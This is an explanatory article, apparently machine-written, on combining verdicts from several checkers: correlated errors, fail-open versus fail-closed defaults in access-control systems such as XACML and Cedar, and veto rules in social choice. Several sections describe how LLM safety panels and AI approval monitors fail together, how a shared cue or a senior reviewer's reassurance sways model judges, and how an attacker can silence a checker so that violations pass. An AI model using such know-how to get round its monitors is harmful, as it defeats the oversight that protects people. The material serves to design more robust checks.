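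When checkers may copy one another, five approvals are less reassuring than four approvals and one objection. A split vote shows that the checkers judged separately, so the four approvals are four pieces of evidence, whereas five identical verdicts may be copies of one verdict. For the same reason, five objections are weaker evidence of a violation than three objections and two approvals, because the whole panel may have copied one false alarm.

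This means the any-veto rule is never the best choice for this panel, however much worse a missed violation is than a false block. The rule is better than requiring two objections only if a missed violation is more than 3,150 times as bad as a false block. But once it is more than about 1,360 times as bad, even the 0.07% chance of a violation in options with five approvals is too high, and the hospital should block those options too.

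Of the careless contractors' 10,000 plans, 30% were violations. For independent checkers, the any-veto rule was the best choice, with errors as bad as 1,680 false blocks. With copying, its errors are as bad as about 19,300 false blocks, which is worse than the 7,000 false blocks from rejecting every plan.

The reversal in the table depends partly on assuming that checkers either copy completely or not at all. In Li and Hai's smoother model, more approvals are always better evidence if the correlation is the same for good and bad options. The pattern can reverse when errors are more correlated on bad options than on good ones. Nearly all the checkers or hardly any then tend to approve a bad option, while a good option more often draws an isolated objection. In one of their examples with nine checkers, approval by all nine is weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight.

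The measured correlations were, on average, almost equal for good and bad items, but some closely linked pairs were more correlated on bad items. Rejecting an option just because everyone likes it would be rash. When a missed violation would do serious harm, it is better to follow unanimous approval with a check that doesn't share the panel's evidence.

### A cue that moves the whole panel

Checkers can also all become less accurate because they see the same message before voting. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested six open-weight language models on six sets of safe and harmful content. Each model judged an item alone, then again after a message about six simulated colleagues. The colleagues either all gave the wrong answer or, in the control condition, said nothing. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

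| Condition | False alarms by the average model | False alarms by the panel | Predicted for the panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Silent colleagues | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Shared wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models judged alone, voting helped, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. The 13-percentage-point gap comes from overlapping errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33, close to the 0.3 in the copying model. Hu and Qu attribute this correlation to items that are difficult for several models at once.

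After the shared wrong answer, the panel flagged all 1,483 safe cases. The models' new, higher error rates explain this failure, because independent errors at those rates would have produced the same result. When most models flag nearly every safe item, correlation (how far their errors fall on the same items) makes almost no difference to the panel's verdicts. For example, suppose five models flag every safe item and the sixth flags a quarter of them. The average false-alarm rate is 87.5%, and every safe item gets at least five flags, whichever items the sixth model picks.

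The cue is still what engineers call a common cause. If Hu and Qu had mixed cases with and without the cue, the errors would have looked strongly linked, because many of them would have occurred together when the cue was present. But nobody could have predicted the collapse from the correlation measured among models judging alone, so a panel that will see a shared summary or discussion has to be tested with one.

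When a model disagreed with the message, it adopted the message's verdict about 75% of the time if that verdict was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". As a result, the panel's rate of missed harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. This small increase would be a poor reason to trust the panel's caution, since a panel that flags everything no longer tells safe content from harmful content.

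Reassurance attributed to a senior reviewer overturned 99.4% of the correct objections by Qwen2.5-7B but none of those by Mistral-7B or OLMo-2-7B. Under an any-veto rule, one model that keeps its objection is enough to block a harmful item. But keeping an objection under pressure doesn't by itself justify a veto. OLMo-2-7B flagged every item, safe or harmful, on the three datasets for which Hu and Qu give the breakdown, even when the simulated colleagues were silent.

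### Separate verdicts and separate evidence

Hu and Qu's results suggest that checkers should record a verdict before they see anyone else's. They can discuss the case afterwards, and the hospital can keep both sets of verdicts to see who changed their mind. Hu and Qu recommend testing designs with separate contexts, which would block the channel they studied. In the one model they could test reliably, telling it to think independently after the cue reversed only 44% of the shifted verdicts.

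Having models judge separately can't remove errors that existed before any discussion. Even alone, the six models were wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Letting models reason step by step before they answer may help somewhat. In Li and Hai's tests, this reduced the correlation between open-weight models on bad items in the fact-checking and misconception tasks, but they found no clear change among the commercial models.

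Having the checkers look at different evidence addresses the cause more directly. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of systems in which software agents trade services, that evaluators can share models, retrieval sources, prompts or tools and therefore make dependent errors. If all five of the hospital's engineers read the manufacturer's battery report, they share a source, so two of them could test a battery themselves instead.

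Suppose the five checkers split into a group of three and a group of two with separate evidence. Within each group, the checkers still all copy one verdict on 30% of options, but the two groups err independently. Under the any-veto rule, the group of three misses 6.56% of violations and the group of two misses 8.8%, so together they miss only 0.58%.

| Panel under the any-veto rule | Missed violations | False blocks |
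|---|---|---|
| Five checkers, one shared source | 6.0% | 17.3% |
| Five checkers, two separate sources | 0.58% | 18.9% |
| Two fully independent checkers | 4.0% | 9.8% |

Using two sources reduces missed violations by about 90% and barely increases false blocks. In the last row, two fully independent checkers make fewer errors of both kinds than five who share a source. The hospital would therefore be safer with two engineers than with its current five, as long as the two judged independently.

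The combining rule can also consider which sources the approvals come from. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on payment approvals. A rule requiring approvals from two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted approvals blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

Each source must also be able to reveal the violation in question. A study of the flight path, for example, can't reveal a faulty battery. Two sources may also have a common origin. If a dealer copied a supplier's brochure onto its website, the brochure and the website are of little use as separate evidence.

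### Measuring joint errors

Even with these precautions, someone has to measure how often the checkers fail together. The direct method is to give every checker the same options, with known correct verdicts, and count the mistakes they share. Under an any-veto rule, the key figure is the share of violations that every checker misses. Multiplying the individual miss rates would assume that the checkers make mistakes independently, which is what the test should check.

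A fairly small test can expose serious dependence. If the five checkers make independent errors, there is only a 3% chance that a test on 100 known violations will include at least one that all five miss. With 30% copying, that chance is 99.8%, and all five will likely miss about six. Confirming that a panel misses only 0.03% of violations takes a much larger test. For 95% confidence, the test would need more than 9,000 violations, with at least one checker catching each of them.

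In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak. Multiplying the checkers' individual miss rates assumes independence, so a very low combined rate calculated this way deserves little trust.

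The correct verdicts must come from outside the panel. Knight and Leveson note that researchers in two earlier experiments assumed that programs were right whenever they agreed, so shared errors would have gone unnoticed. A hospital that treated unanimous approval as proof of safety would have the same problem, because it would count the drones that every engineer wrongly approved as successes.

Predictions of a jury's accuracy improve a great deal once the joint error rates are known. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared predicted with observed accuracy for juries made by sampling one model repeatedly, using LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between answers. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Including the measured correlation reduced the median error to 0.8 points.

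The measurements hold only for options like those in the test. They can be far too optimistic if a search through many options tends to find the ones that all the checkers wrongly approve.

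## What should happen when a checker gives no verdict?

The error rates so far assume that every checker returns a verdict. Real checkers crash, time out or return unreadable output. The combining rule then either fails open, treating the missing verdict as approval, or fails closed, treating it as an objection.

### Four reasons for silence

Suppose one of the hospital's checkers returns no verdict on the plan for lockers in local shops. The check may not apply, for example because the checker inspects drones. The hospital can ignore the missing verdict as long as someone has established that the check is irrelevant.

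A checker may abstain because it looked at the plan and found the case too hard. An abstention can be a warning, because a plan that a checker can't judge is probably unusual. A timeout usually has more to do with the checker's computer than with the plan, although a very long or deliberately convoluted plan can also cause one. The checker may also have answered in a form that the counting program can't read, such as "not OK" where the program expects "forbid". Someone can often recover the verdict from such an answer.

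Access-control languages make a coarser distinction. In *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016) distinguish "not applicable", when no policy covers the request, from "indeterminate", when an error occurs during evaluation.

When several checkers test the same constraint, silence can have a likelihood ratio like any other verdict. If checkers are silent equally often on violations and on acceptable options, the ratio is 1, and the hospital should decide as if the silent checkers were not on the panel. In the five-checker panel, where 1% of options are violations and a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false block, the best threshold stays at two objections when one or two checkers are silent and drops to one when three are.

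When a stakeholder gives no verdict, knowing how they would probably decide doesn't settle what to do. A patient who hasn't answered the hospital's letter hasn't consented, however likely she is to agree. Under some rules, silence is neither a veto nor an approval. In the UN Security Council, for example, a permanent member's abstention doesn't block a resolution, but it doesn't count toward the nine votes the resolution needs.

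### How the wording sets the default

When a checker gives no verdict, a rule that counts objections treats the silence as approval (it fails open), while a rule that counts approvals treats it as an objection (it fails closed). This is true for any threshold. Let o be the number of objections, s the number of silent checkers and v the objection threshold.

- "v objections block" lets an option through when o < v.
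- "n − v + 1 approvals are needed" lets it through only when o + s < v.

If a power cut silences all five checkers, "one objection blocks" permits everything and "all must approve" permits nothing.

A programmer can accidentally make "all must approve" fail open too. In many programming languages, the test "does every item in this list pass?" returns true for an empty list. A program that only tests whether every verdict received so far is an approval will therefore permit a plan that nobody has checked. To fail closed, the program has to compare the number of approvals with the number of checkers that should have answered.

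### What each default costs

Suppose five checkers each cover a different constraint, never err when they give a verdict, and independently give no verdict on 1% of requests. All five give verdicts on 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of requests. A rule that fails closed blocks the other 4.9%. A rule that fails open blocks none of those for a missing verdict, but it lets through every violation of a constraint whose only checker gave no verdict.

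The next table compares these five guards with the five-checker panel, whose members all test the same constraint. The panel blocks when two members object. Like the guards, its members give no verdict 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Default | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five constraints, one faultless guard each | open | 1% | 0% |
| Five constraints, one faultless guard each | closed | 0% | 4.9% |
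| Five-checker panel, two objections block | open | 0.78% | 2.2% |
| Five-checker panel, two objections block | closed | 0.65% | 3.1% |

The default matters much less for the panel, where the other four checkers usually make up for a missing verdict, than for the separate guards. If 100 of 10,000 plans each break one constraint, guards that fail closed wrongly block about 485 acceptable plans, while guards that fail open let through about one violation. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if a missed violation is more than about 485 times as bad as a false block.

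That comparison assumes that missing verdicts are accidental, but often they aren't. If the 1% comes from a single long outage, nothing enforces the constraint for about 88 hours in a year, and anyone who knows this can wait for the outage or cause it. In version 3.0 of XACML, OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the customer is a credit risk. The customer may be able to use privacy controls to hide that fact, or someone may take down the server that stores it.

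If a checker is more likely to be silent on violations than on acceptable plans, its silence is evidence of a violation. Suppose 0.2% of plans break the privacy rule and a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false block. The hospital should then block on silence if the privacy checker is more than about five times as likely to be silent on a violation as on an acceptable plan. An attacker who can switch the checker off will easily push the ratio above five.

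A panel that fails open also gives no protection during a shared outage. If all five members run on one server that is down 1% of the time, the panel misses 1.7% of violations.

Retrying is often better than either default. If a second attempt also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first, each guard gives no verdict on only 0.01% of requests, and failing closed stops only 0.05% of them. Retrying doesn't help when something in the plan causes the failure.

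### Fail-safe defaults, and the harm of blocking

The best-known argument for failing closed comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) propose the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which tells designers to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". The system refuses a request unless it finds a reason to allow it.

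One advantage of refusing when a checker gives no verdict is that people notice wrong refusals. Someone who is wrongly locked out will complain, probably the same day, so the mistake tends to get fixed. An error that wrongly allows access can last for years. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that such an error goes unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users seldom try to get in where they shouldn't.

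The principle works only if refusal is safe. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which people can open from the inside but not from the outside. If a broken alarm also locked the door from the inside, the default would be dangerous. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* itself counts "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation, along with the unauthorized release and modification of information.

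Margheri and colleagues describe a European prescription service in which both kinds of harm are possible. When a patient needs a medicine while abroad, the local pharmacist requests the prescription from her home country, where a system checks the request against her consent before releasing the prescription. The service forbids any action that no rule authorises. If the consent record is unreachable, this default protects her privacy but may leave her without the medicine.

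Blocking is only as safe as the fallback, so the hospital should choose a default for each checker rather than one for the whole system. It might fail closed when the drone inspector gives no verdict, since relatives can still collect the medicines, and fail open when the budget spreadsheet is down for an afternoon.

### Deny-overrides, step by step

XACML handles missing results in more detail than most voting rules do. Suppose a driver's app requests a patient's address from the hospital's computer, and two rules cover the request. The duty rule permits drivers on duty to see addresses on their route. The consent rule denies access if the patient has refused to share her address.

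A rule returns its effect, Permit or Deny, if it matches the request and its condition is true. If it doesn't match or the condition is false, it returns NotApplicable. If an error prevents the computer from determining which case applies, the rule returns Indeterminate, with a letter for the effect it might have returned. An error in the consent rule gives Indeterminate{D}, because that rule can deny a request but can't permit one. An error in the duty rule gives Indeterminate{P}. A policy that contains rules of both kinds can return Indeterminate{DP}.

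Deny-overrides combines the results by going down this list and stopping at the first line that fits.

| Step | The results include | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a Deny | Deny |
| 2 | an Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| 3 | an Indeterminate{D}, and also a Permit or an Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| 4 | an Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} |
| 5 | a Permit | Permit |
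| 6 | an Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{P} |
| 7 | none of these | NotApplicable |

If the patient has refused, step 1 gives Deny, even if other checks fail. If the consent database is down and the driver is on duty, step 3 gives Indeterminate{DP}, since the missing result might have been a Deny. If the duty roster is down and the patient hasn't refused, step 6 gives Indeterminate{P}. But if another rule permits the driver's request, step 5 gives Permit, because the failed rule could only have added a second Permit.

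Deny-overrides returns Permit or Deny only when the missing results couldn't change the answer. In *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies*, Mejri and Yahyaoui (2016) model XACML with a three-valued logic (true, false and unknown) in which "false and unknown" is false, but "true and unknown" is unknown. If five checkers must all approve, one objection settles the result even if the other verdicts are missing, while four approvals don't settle it until the fifth verdict arrives.

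An older version of deny-overrides for combining whole policies turned an error into a Deny. In a 2008 discussion on OASIS's mailing list, one participant noted that if a possible Deny counts as a Deny, nobody can tell whether the refusal was real. The hospital would not know whether the patient had refused or the database was down. With the newer version, the computer can report which piece of information was missing, and the app can supply it and resubmit the request. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML 3.0, keeps the seven steps unchanged.

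### From "indeterminate" to a decision

XACML leaves the final decision about whether the driver sees the address to a separate program, the enforcement point, and defines three types. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access unless the result is Permit. A permit-biased one grants access unless the result is Deny. For the basic type, the standard doesn't define what happens when the result is Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Two hospitals could therefore use deny-overrides with identical rules and make opposite decisions about access when the consent database goes down.

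With a permit-biased enforcement point, an intruder can also get in by sending a request that no policy covers, as Ramli (2015) explains in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming*. OASIS warns that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, and that one web address can have several spellings, for instance with percent codes in place of letters. A rule that forbids one spelling may not match another. OASIS strongly recommends against treating NotApplicable as Permit unless the matching rules cover every possible form of a request.

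Even a deny-biased enforcement point can fail open. By default, when XACML can't find information it needs to match a rule to a request, it treats the rule as not matching. If the patient's refusal is missing from her record, the consent rule returns NotApplicable and the duty rule returns Permit, so deny-overrides returns Permit, which the enforcement point can't distinguish from any other Permit. To prevent this, whoever writes the consent rule must mark the information as required, so that its absence produces Indeterminate.

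### The other combining rules

XACML's other rules handle gaps differently. The table applies five of them to one rule that permits and one that denies.

| Combining rule | Permit and Deny | Permit, and an error in the denying rule | Errors in both rules | Neither rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
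| first-applicable | result of the first rule | Permit if the permitting rule comes first, otherwise Indeterminate | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The names of the last two are easy to misread. Deny-unless-permit sounds strict, and it does fail closed, but it is the any-approver rule, so a single Permit overrides any number of Denies. Permit-unless-deny is the any-veto rule, but it fails open, so a missing verdict does not block approval.

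To get a veto that fails closed, the hospital can nest the rules by giving each checker its own policy that covers every request, wrapping the checker's verdict in deny-unless-permit, and combining the policies with deny-overrides. Each wrapped policy returns Permit or Deny, and silence becomes Deny, so every checker has to approve. For a checker whose silence should count as approval, such as the budget spreadsheet, the hospital uses permit-unless-deny as the wrapper. Either kind of checker can still veto by returning Deny. A checker that fails closed must return an explicit Permit when its check doesn't apply, or the drone inspector will block the lockers.

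### Defaults in current software

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules. According to its documentation, it denies a request unless a permit policy grants it, and one satisfied forbid policy overrides every permit. But if a policy causes an error, Cedar skips it. An error in a permit policy can therefore cause a refusal but not an approval, while an error in a forbid policy removes a veto and may let the request through.

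Cedar's developers deliberately chose to skip policies that produce errors. A comment in the source code describes skipping as the only mode at present and mentions that they debated others. Cedar's security guide warns application developers that evaluation ignores a policy with an error. Since the response also identifies the policies that failed, an application that relies on a forbid policy can check whether that policy is among them and, if so, refuse the request itself.

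Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Cedar policies to control which tools AI agents may use on one of its services. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, that service denies all actions by default, and a forbid policy overrides a permit. AWS (2025), in *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, describes the same rules for its general access system, except that the account's root user has full access by default. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that also denies a request if no permit applies, but a priority setting determines whether a forbid overrides a permit. Denying by default therefore doesn't guarantee a veto, because it only blocks requests that no rule permits, and a veto must also block requests that a rule does permit.

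### Fourteen judges and their missing verdicts

Jain and colleagues measured how much missing verdicts can distort a vote. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge that feedback, to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models. The error in the table is the largest gap, across those six models, between the estimated share and the true one.

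| Rule for accepting feedback | Missing verdicts | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 14 judges approve | 9.7% | 14.8 |
| At least 8 of 14 judges approve | 3.5% | 4.8 |
| Fewer than 4 of 14 judges object | 3.5% | 2.8 |

For most of the missing verdicts that Jain and colleagues repaired, the judge had answered but the program couldn't read the answer. The judge might have written "incorrect" where the program required "invalid", or misquoted the feedback so that the program couldn't match it. The researchers standardised the labels, matched similar wording and aligned the line numbers, which reduced the share of missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5%. This repair cut the majority rule's error by 10 points, while switching to a rule that blocks at four objections cut the error by only 2 more.

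The majority rule was so sensitive because it required eight approvals, so every missing verdict counted as an objection. If each verdict had gone missing independently 9.7% of the time, a piece of feedback would have lost seven or more of its 14 verdicts only about once in 7,000 cases. The large error suggests that missing verdicts, like errors, can be correlated, as would happen if several judges failed to return a verdict on the same awkward feedback.

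A rule that blocks at four objections counts a missing verdict as an approval, and the repair hardly changed its results. The alternative rule requires 10 approvals out of 14, so it fails closed when a verdict is missing. It did only slightly worse, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Before the repair, missing verdicts were more common than invalid feedback.

This result supports failing open less strongly than it seems to. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose four as the threshold, so its error may exceed 2.8 points on new data. The four-objection rule accepted 95.5% of valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback. In 100 typical items, it would wrongly reject about four valid ones and wrongly accept about five invalid ones. These mistakes almost cancel out when estimating the share of feedback that is valid, but they wouldn't if the hospital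 were approving drones, because rejecting four safe drones doesn't make up for approving five unsafe ones.

Lowering the threshold further would not have fixed this. Even after the repair, between 26% and 29% of the invalid items (the paper gives both figures) were recognised by none of the 14 judges, so a rule that let any single judge veto an item would still have let those through.

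## What changes when the veto holders are people with interests?

An engineer who tests batteries has nothing to gain from the result, but the patients, nurses and shopkeepers affected by a delivery plan have a stake in it, and some of them hold vetoes. Their vetoes create problems that error rates don't measure. A stakeholder may vote against her own judgement to steer the outcome, or refuse a plan she likes until someone pays her to accept it.

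### Rights before votes

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people first exercise their rights as they see fit, which rules out some options, and society then chooses among the rest. For example, a patient who refuses to share her address rules out every plan that would share it.

The order matters because rights can clash with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In 1970 Sen published an example with a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to.

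| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | prude reads | lewd man reads |
| Lewd man | prude reads | lewd man reads | nobody reads |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book when the other doesn't.

- "Prude reads" is out, because the prude would rather nobody read it and the choice between the two is his.
- "Nobody reads" is out, because the lewd man would rather read it and that choice is his.
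- "Lewd man reads" is out, because both men prefer "prude reads".

Sen proved that a rule can rule out every option if it accepts all possible preferences, follows unanimous ones, and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options.

On Nozick's view, the prude declines to read the book, the lewd man reads it, and society has no choice left to make. Both men would have preferred that only the prude read it, so putting rights first gives them both an outcome they like less. Stakeholders can waive their own vetoes, so the two could agree that the prude will read the book if the lewd man doesn't. But each would be tempted to cheat, and enforcing the deal would mean checking what somebody reads in private.

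The paradox arises only if rights and unanimous preferences are applied at the same stage. If a hospital first uses rights to rule out options, then consults preferences only about the rest, it will always get an answer unless no options are left.

### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock justified vetoes by weighing their costs and benefits. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which decisions will come up. She will bear external costs whenever other people decide against her interests. These costs fall as the rule requires more approvals, and they disappear under unanimity because she can refuse. But each added approval raises the costs of reaching agreement, such as time and bargaining, most steeply near unanimity. The best rule for her is the one that minimizes the sum of the two kinds of cost.

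Suppose five towns share the delivery service, and one town expects the costs in the table. Its external costs are a quarter as high for a minor matter as for an ordinary one, and ten times as high for a grave matter.

| Approvals needed | Cost of agreeing | External cost, ordinary matter | Total, minor | Total, ordinary | Total, grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 21 | 81 | 801 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 16 | 52 | 484 |
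| 3 | 10 | 20 | **15** | 30 | 210 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 22 | **28** | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

The towns should decide minor matters by majority and give each town a veto only over serious ones. Majority rule has no special status in this model. A plan that is good overall can still harm one town, so the argument doesn't depend on the objecting town knowing better than the others.

Hoffer and Niederjohn ran an experiment in which groups could choose any rule from one leader's decision to unanimity. They say research based on the model has mostly compared simple majority with unanimity. That comparison is too narrow, because in the example the best rule for ordinary matters is four approvals out of five. If a plan would seriously harm only one town, a designated veto for that town protects it without requiring the other four to agree among themselves.

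### Veto players and the status quo

A veto also favours the status quo. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, so a change can happen only if no veto player prefers the status quo to it.

Suppose the hospital delivers twice a week. Its budget office would like four deliveries, the nurses six and the patients ten, and each prefers whatever number is closest to its own. The budget office will accept anything from two to six, because two and six are equally far from four. The nurses will accept up to ten and the patients up to eighteen. All three can agree only on numbers from two to six. A fourth veto player who wanted three deliveries would cut the range to between two and four, but one who wanted five wouldn't change it. A new veto player therefore blocks more changes only if it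 objects to something the existing ones would accept.

If the hospital already delivered five times a week, nothing could change. The budget office would block any increase, and the nurses and patients would block any cut. The same is true of every number from four to ten, even though two of the three players want more than five.

The status quo stays in place unless every veto holder agrees to change it, which is fair only if the status quo is fair. While relatives have to collect medicines at the counter, every veto harms patients who have no relatives nearby. The outcome also depends on who can make proposals. Starting from two deliveries a week, the budget office could propose four, its preferred number, and get it, while the patients could use the right to propose to get close to six.

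It can be hard to tell who holds a veto. The US Congress can override the president's veto with two-thirds majorities, and British monarchs keep a formal veto that none has used since 1708. McGann and Latner (2013) dispute the assumption that every party in a coalition government is a veto player, and they did not find the inflexibility that veto player theory predicts for consensus democracies.

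### Cycles and unranked options

Vetoes can also prevent a well-known problem with majority voting. Suppose one voter ranks the plans van, lockers, nurse, another ranks them lockers, nurse, van, and a third ranks them nurse, van, lockers. Two of the three prefer the van to the lockers, two prefer the lockers to the nurse, and two prefer the nurse to the van. Whichever plan the hospital picks, a majority prefers another.

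The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out when this can happen. A winning coalition is a group large enough to make one option beat another. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member who belongs to all of them. Nakamura proved that a rule always leaves at least one option unbeaten exactly when there are fewer options than this number. If q of n voters must agree and q is less than n, the number is n/(n − q), rounded up.

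| Votes needed, out of five | Nakamura number | Most options with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | infinite | any number |

If one person's consent is always necessary, she belongs to every winning coalition, so the Nakamura number is infinite and the group's preferences cannot form a cycle. A cycle would require her to prefer the van to the lockers, the lockers to the nurse and the nurse to the van, which no consistent person does. But she also gains a great deal of power, because no option can beat her favourite.

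Giving everyone a veto over these comparisons spreads that power, but it leaves many pairs of plans unranked, because one plan then beats another only if all the voters prefer it. If five voters rank plans at random, they all agree on only one pair in sixteen, on average. The hospital can still rule out any plan that everyone likes less than some other plan, but it needs something else, such as its utility score, to choose among the rest.

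### When voters suppress their doubts

As with the five checkers, someone whose objection matters only if everyone else approves may ignore her own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built a model of juries on this idea in *Convicting the Innocent*. A vote to acquit is an objection that blocks conviction, so convicting an innocent person corresponds to missing a violation. They showed that requiring unanimity may make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

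Suppose five veto holders vote on plans, half of which are acceptable. Each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and all of them consider blocking an acceptable plan as bad as approving an unacceptable one. Judging only by her own bad impression, a voter would put the chance that the plan is acceptable at 30%. But her veto matters only if the other four approve. If they vote honestly, there are then four good impressions and one bad one, which raises the chance to about 93%, so she should approve despite her doubt.

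But if everyone reasons this way, approvals carry no information, and a voter with a doubt should object after all. In equilibrium, where no voter gains by changing strategy alone, each suppresses a doubt 58% of the time. A voter then approves 87.5% of acceptable plans and 70.8% of bad ones. Four such approvals multiply the odds that a plan is acceptable by (0.875/0.708)⁴, or about 2.33, which exactly cancels the effect of a voter's own doubt.

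| Five voters | Bad plans approved | Acceptable plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone honest | 0.24% | 83% |
| Unanimity, strategic voters | 17.8% | 49% |
| Majority | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than majority rule on both measures. Under majority rule, a vote matters only when the other four split two against two, so a voter does best by honestly following their own impression. The gap widens as the group grows. Under unanimity, twelve strategic voters approve 21% of bad plans, and the rate approaches 23% for very large groups, whereas under majority rule it approaches zero.

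Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the prediction in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They used juries of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and let some juries deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

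Later experiments also found strategic voting, though usually less of it than the model predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports this pattern with larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt. In most such experiments, participants know exactly how reliable their information is. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) reports an experiment that withheld this knowledge and found that participants could still vote strategically.

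The prediction also depends on what follows a split vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) added the possibility of a mistrial or communication between jurors. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a lone doubter can cause a new trial but not an acquittal. Coughlan identified conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then does better than any other rule. A hospital that gives its reviewers vetoes should therefore have them record separate verdicts, then let them discuss their doubts before they vote.

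Strategic suppression of doubts is a problem when voters are all judging the same fact. But if a patient is deciding whether to share her own address, the fact that four others have agreed to share theirs gives her no reason to change her mind.

### Holding out for a better deal

A stakeholder can misuse a veto in the opposite way, by blocking a plan she would be happy to accept. Suppose the locker plan needs space in four particular shops. It is worth 100 to the hospital, and hosting a locker costs each shopkeeper 10, so the plan creates a gain of 60. If three shopkeepers agree to take 10 each, the fourth can ask for anything up to 70. Each would therefore like to sign last, which delays the plan. If all four demand 30, the total price of 120 is more than the plan is worth to the hospital, and the plan collapses even though everybody could have gained from it.

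This is called hold-up, and it is one reason Buchanan and Tullock expected the difficulty of reaching agreement to rise so steeply near unanimity. If the hospital needs only three of the four shops, a shopkeeper who asks for too much loses the contract, so the demands fall towards 10.

The parliament of Poland and Lithuania gave every deputy a veto, the *liberum veto*, that could stop a law and end the whole session. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use it, and the constitution of 1791 abolished it.

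Asking for payment isn't always an abuse of the veto. A shopkeeper who wants 10 is only asking the hospital to cover her costs, but the hospital can't easily tell whether those costs are 10 or 30. It can limit the damage from abuse by keeping each veto narrow. If a patient's veto covers only her own address, she can't use it to bargain over lockers.

### Vetoes in limited supply

Another way to limit hold-up is to give each stakeholder a fixed number of vetoes. Dennis Mueller proposed the simplest version, voting by veto, in 1978. Each of n voters submits a proposal, and the status quo is added to make n + 1 options. The voters then take turns striking out one option each, which leaves one.

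No voter ends up with her worst option, because she can strike it out if nobody else has. The other voters are likely to strike out a greedy proposal, so each voter has a reason to suggest something the others can accept. The status quo also loses its advantage, since the voters can strike it out like any other option.

Hervé Moulin extended the idea to any number of voters and options in 1981. Under his proportional veto, a group of t out of n voters can block

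ceil(mt/n) − 1

of the m options, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. The group can block a particular option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

For four stakeholders, one option more or less makes a large difference.

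| Stakeholders acting together | Can block, out of five options | Can block, out of four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with four voters and five options. The next table uses the rankings from that example, with the hospital's plans in place of the lettered options. Suppose all five plans have already passed the privacy, budget and safety checks.

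| | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | van | courier | nurse | lockers | drones |
| Town council | courier | van | nurse | lockers | drones |
| Shopkeepers | lockers | courier | van | nurse | drones |
| Patients | drones | nurse | lockers | van | courier |
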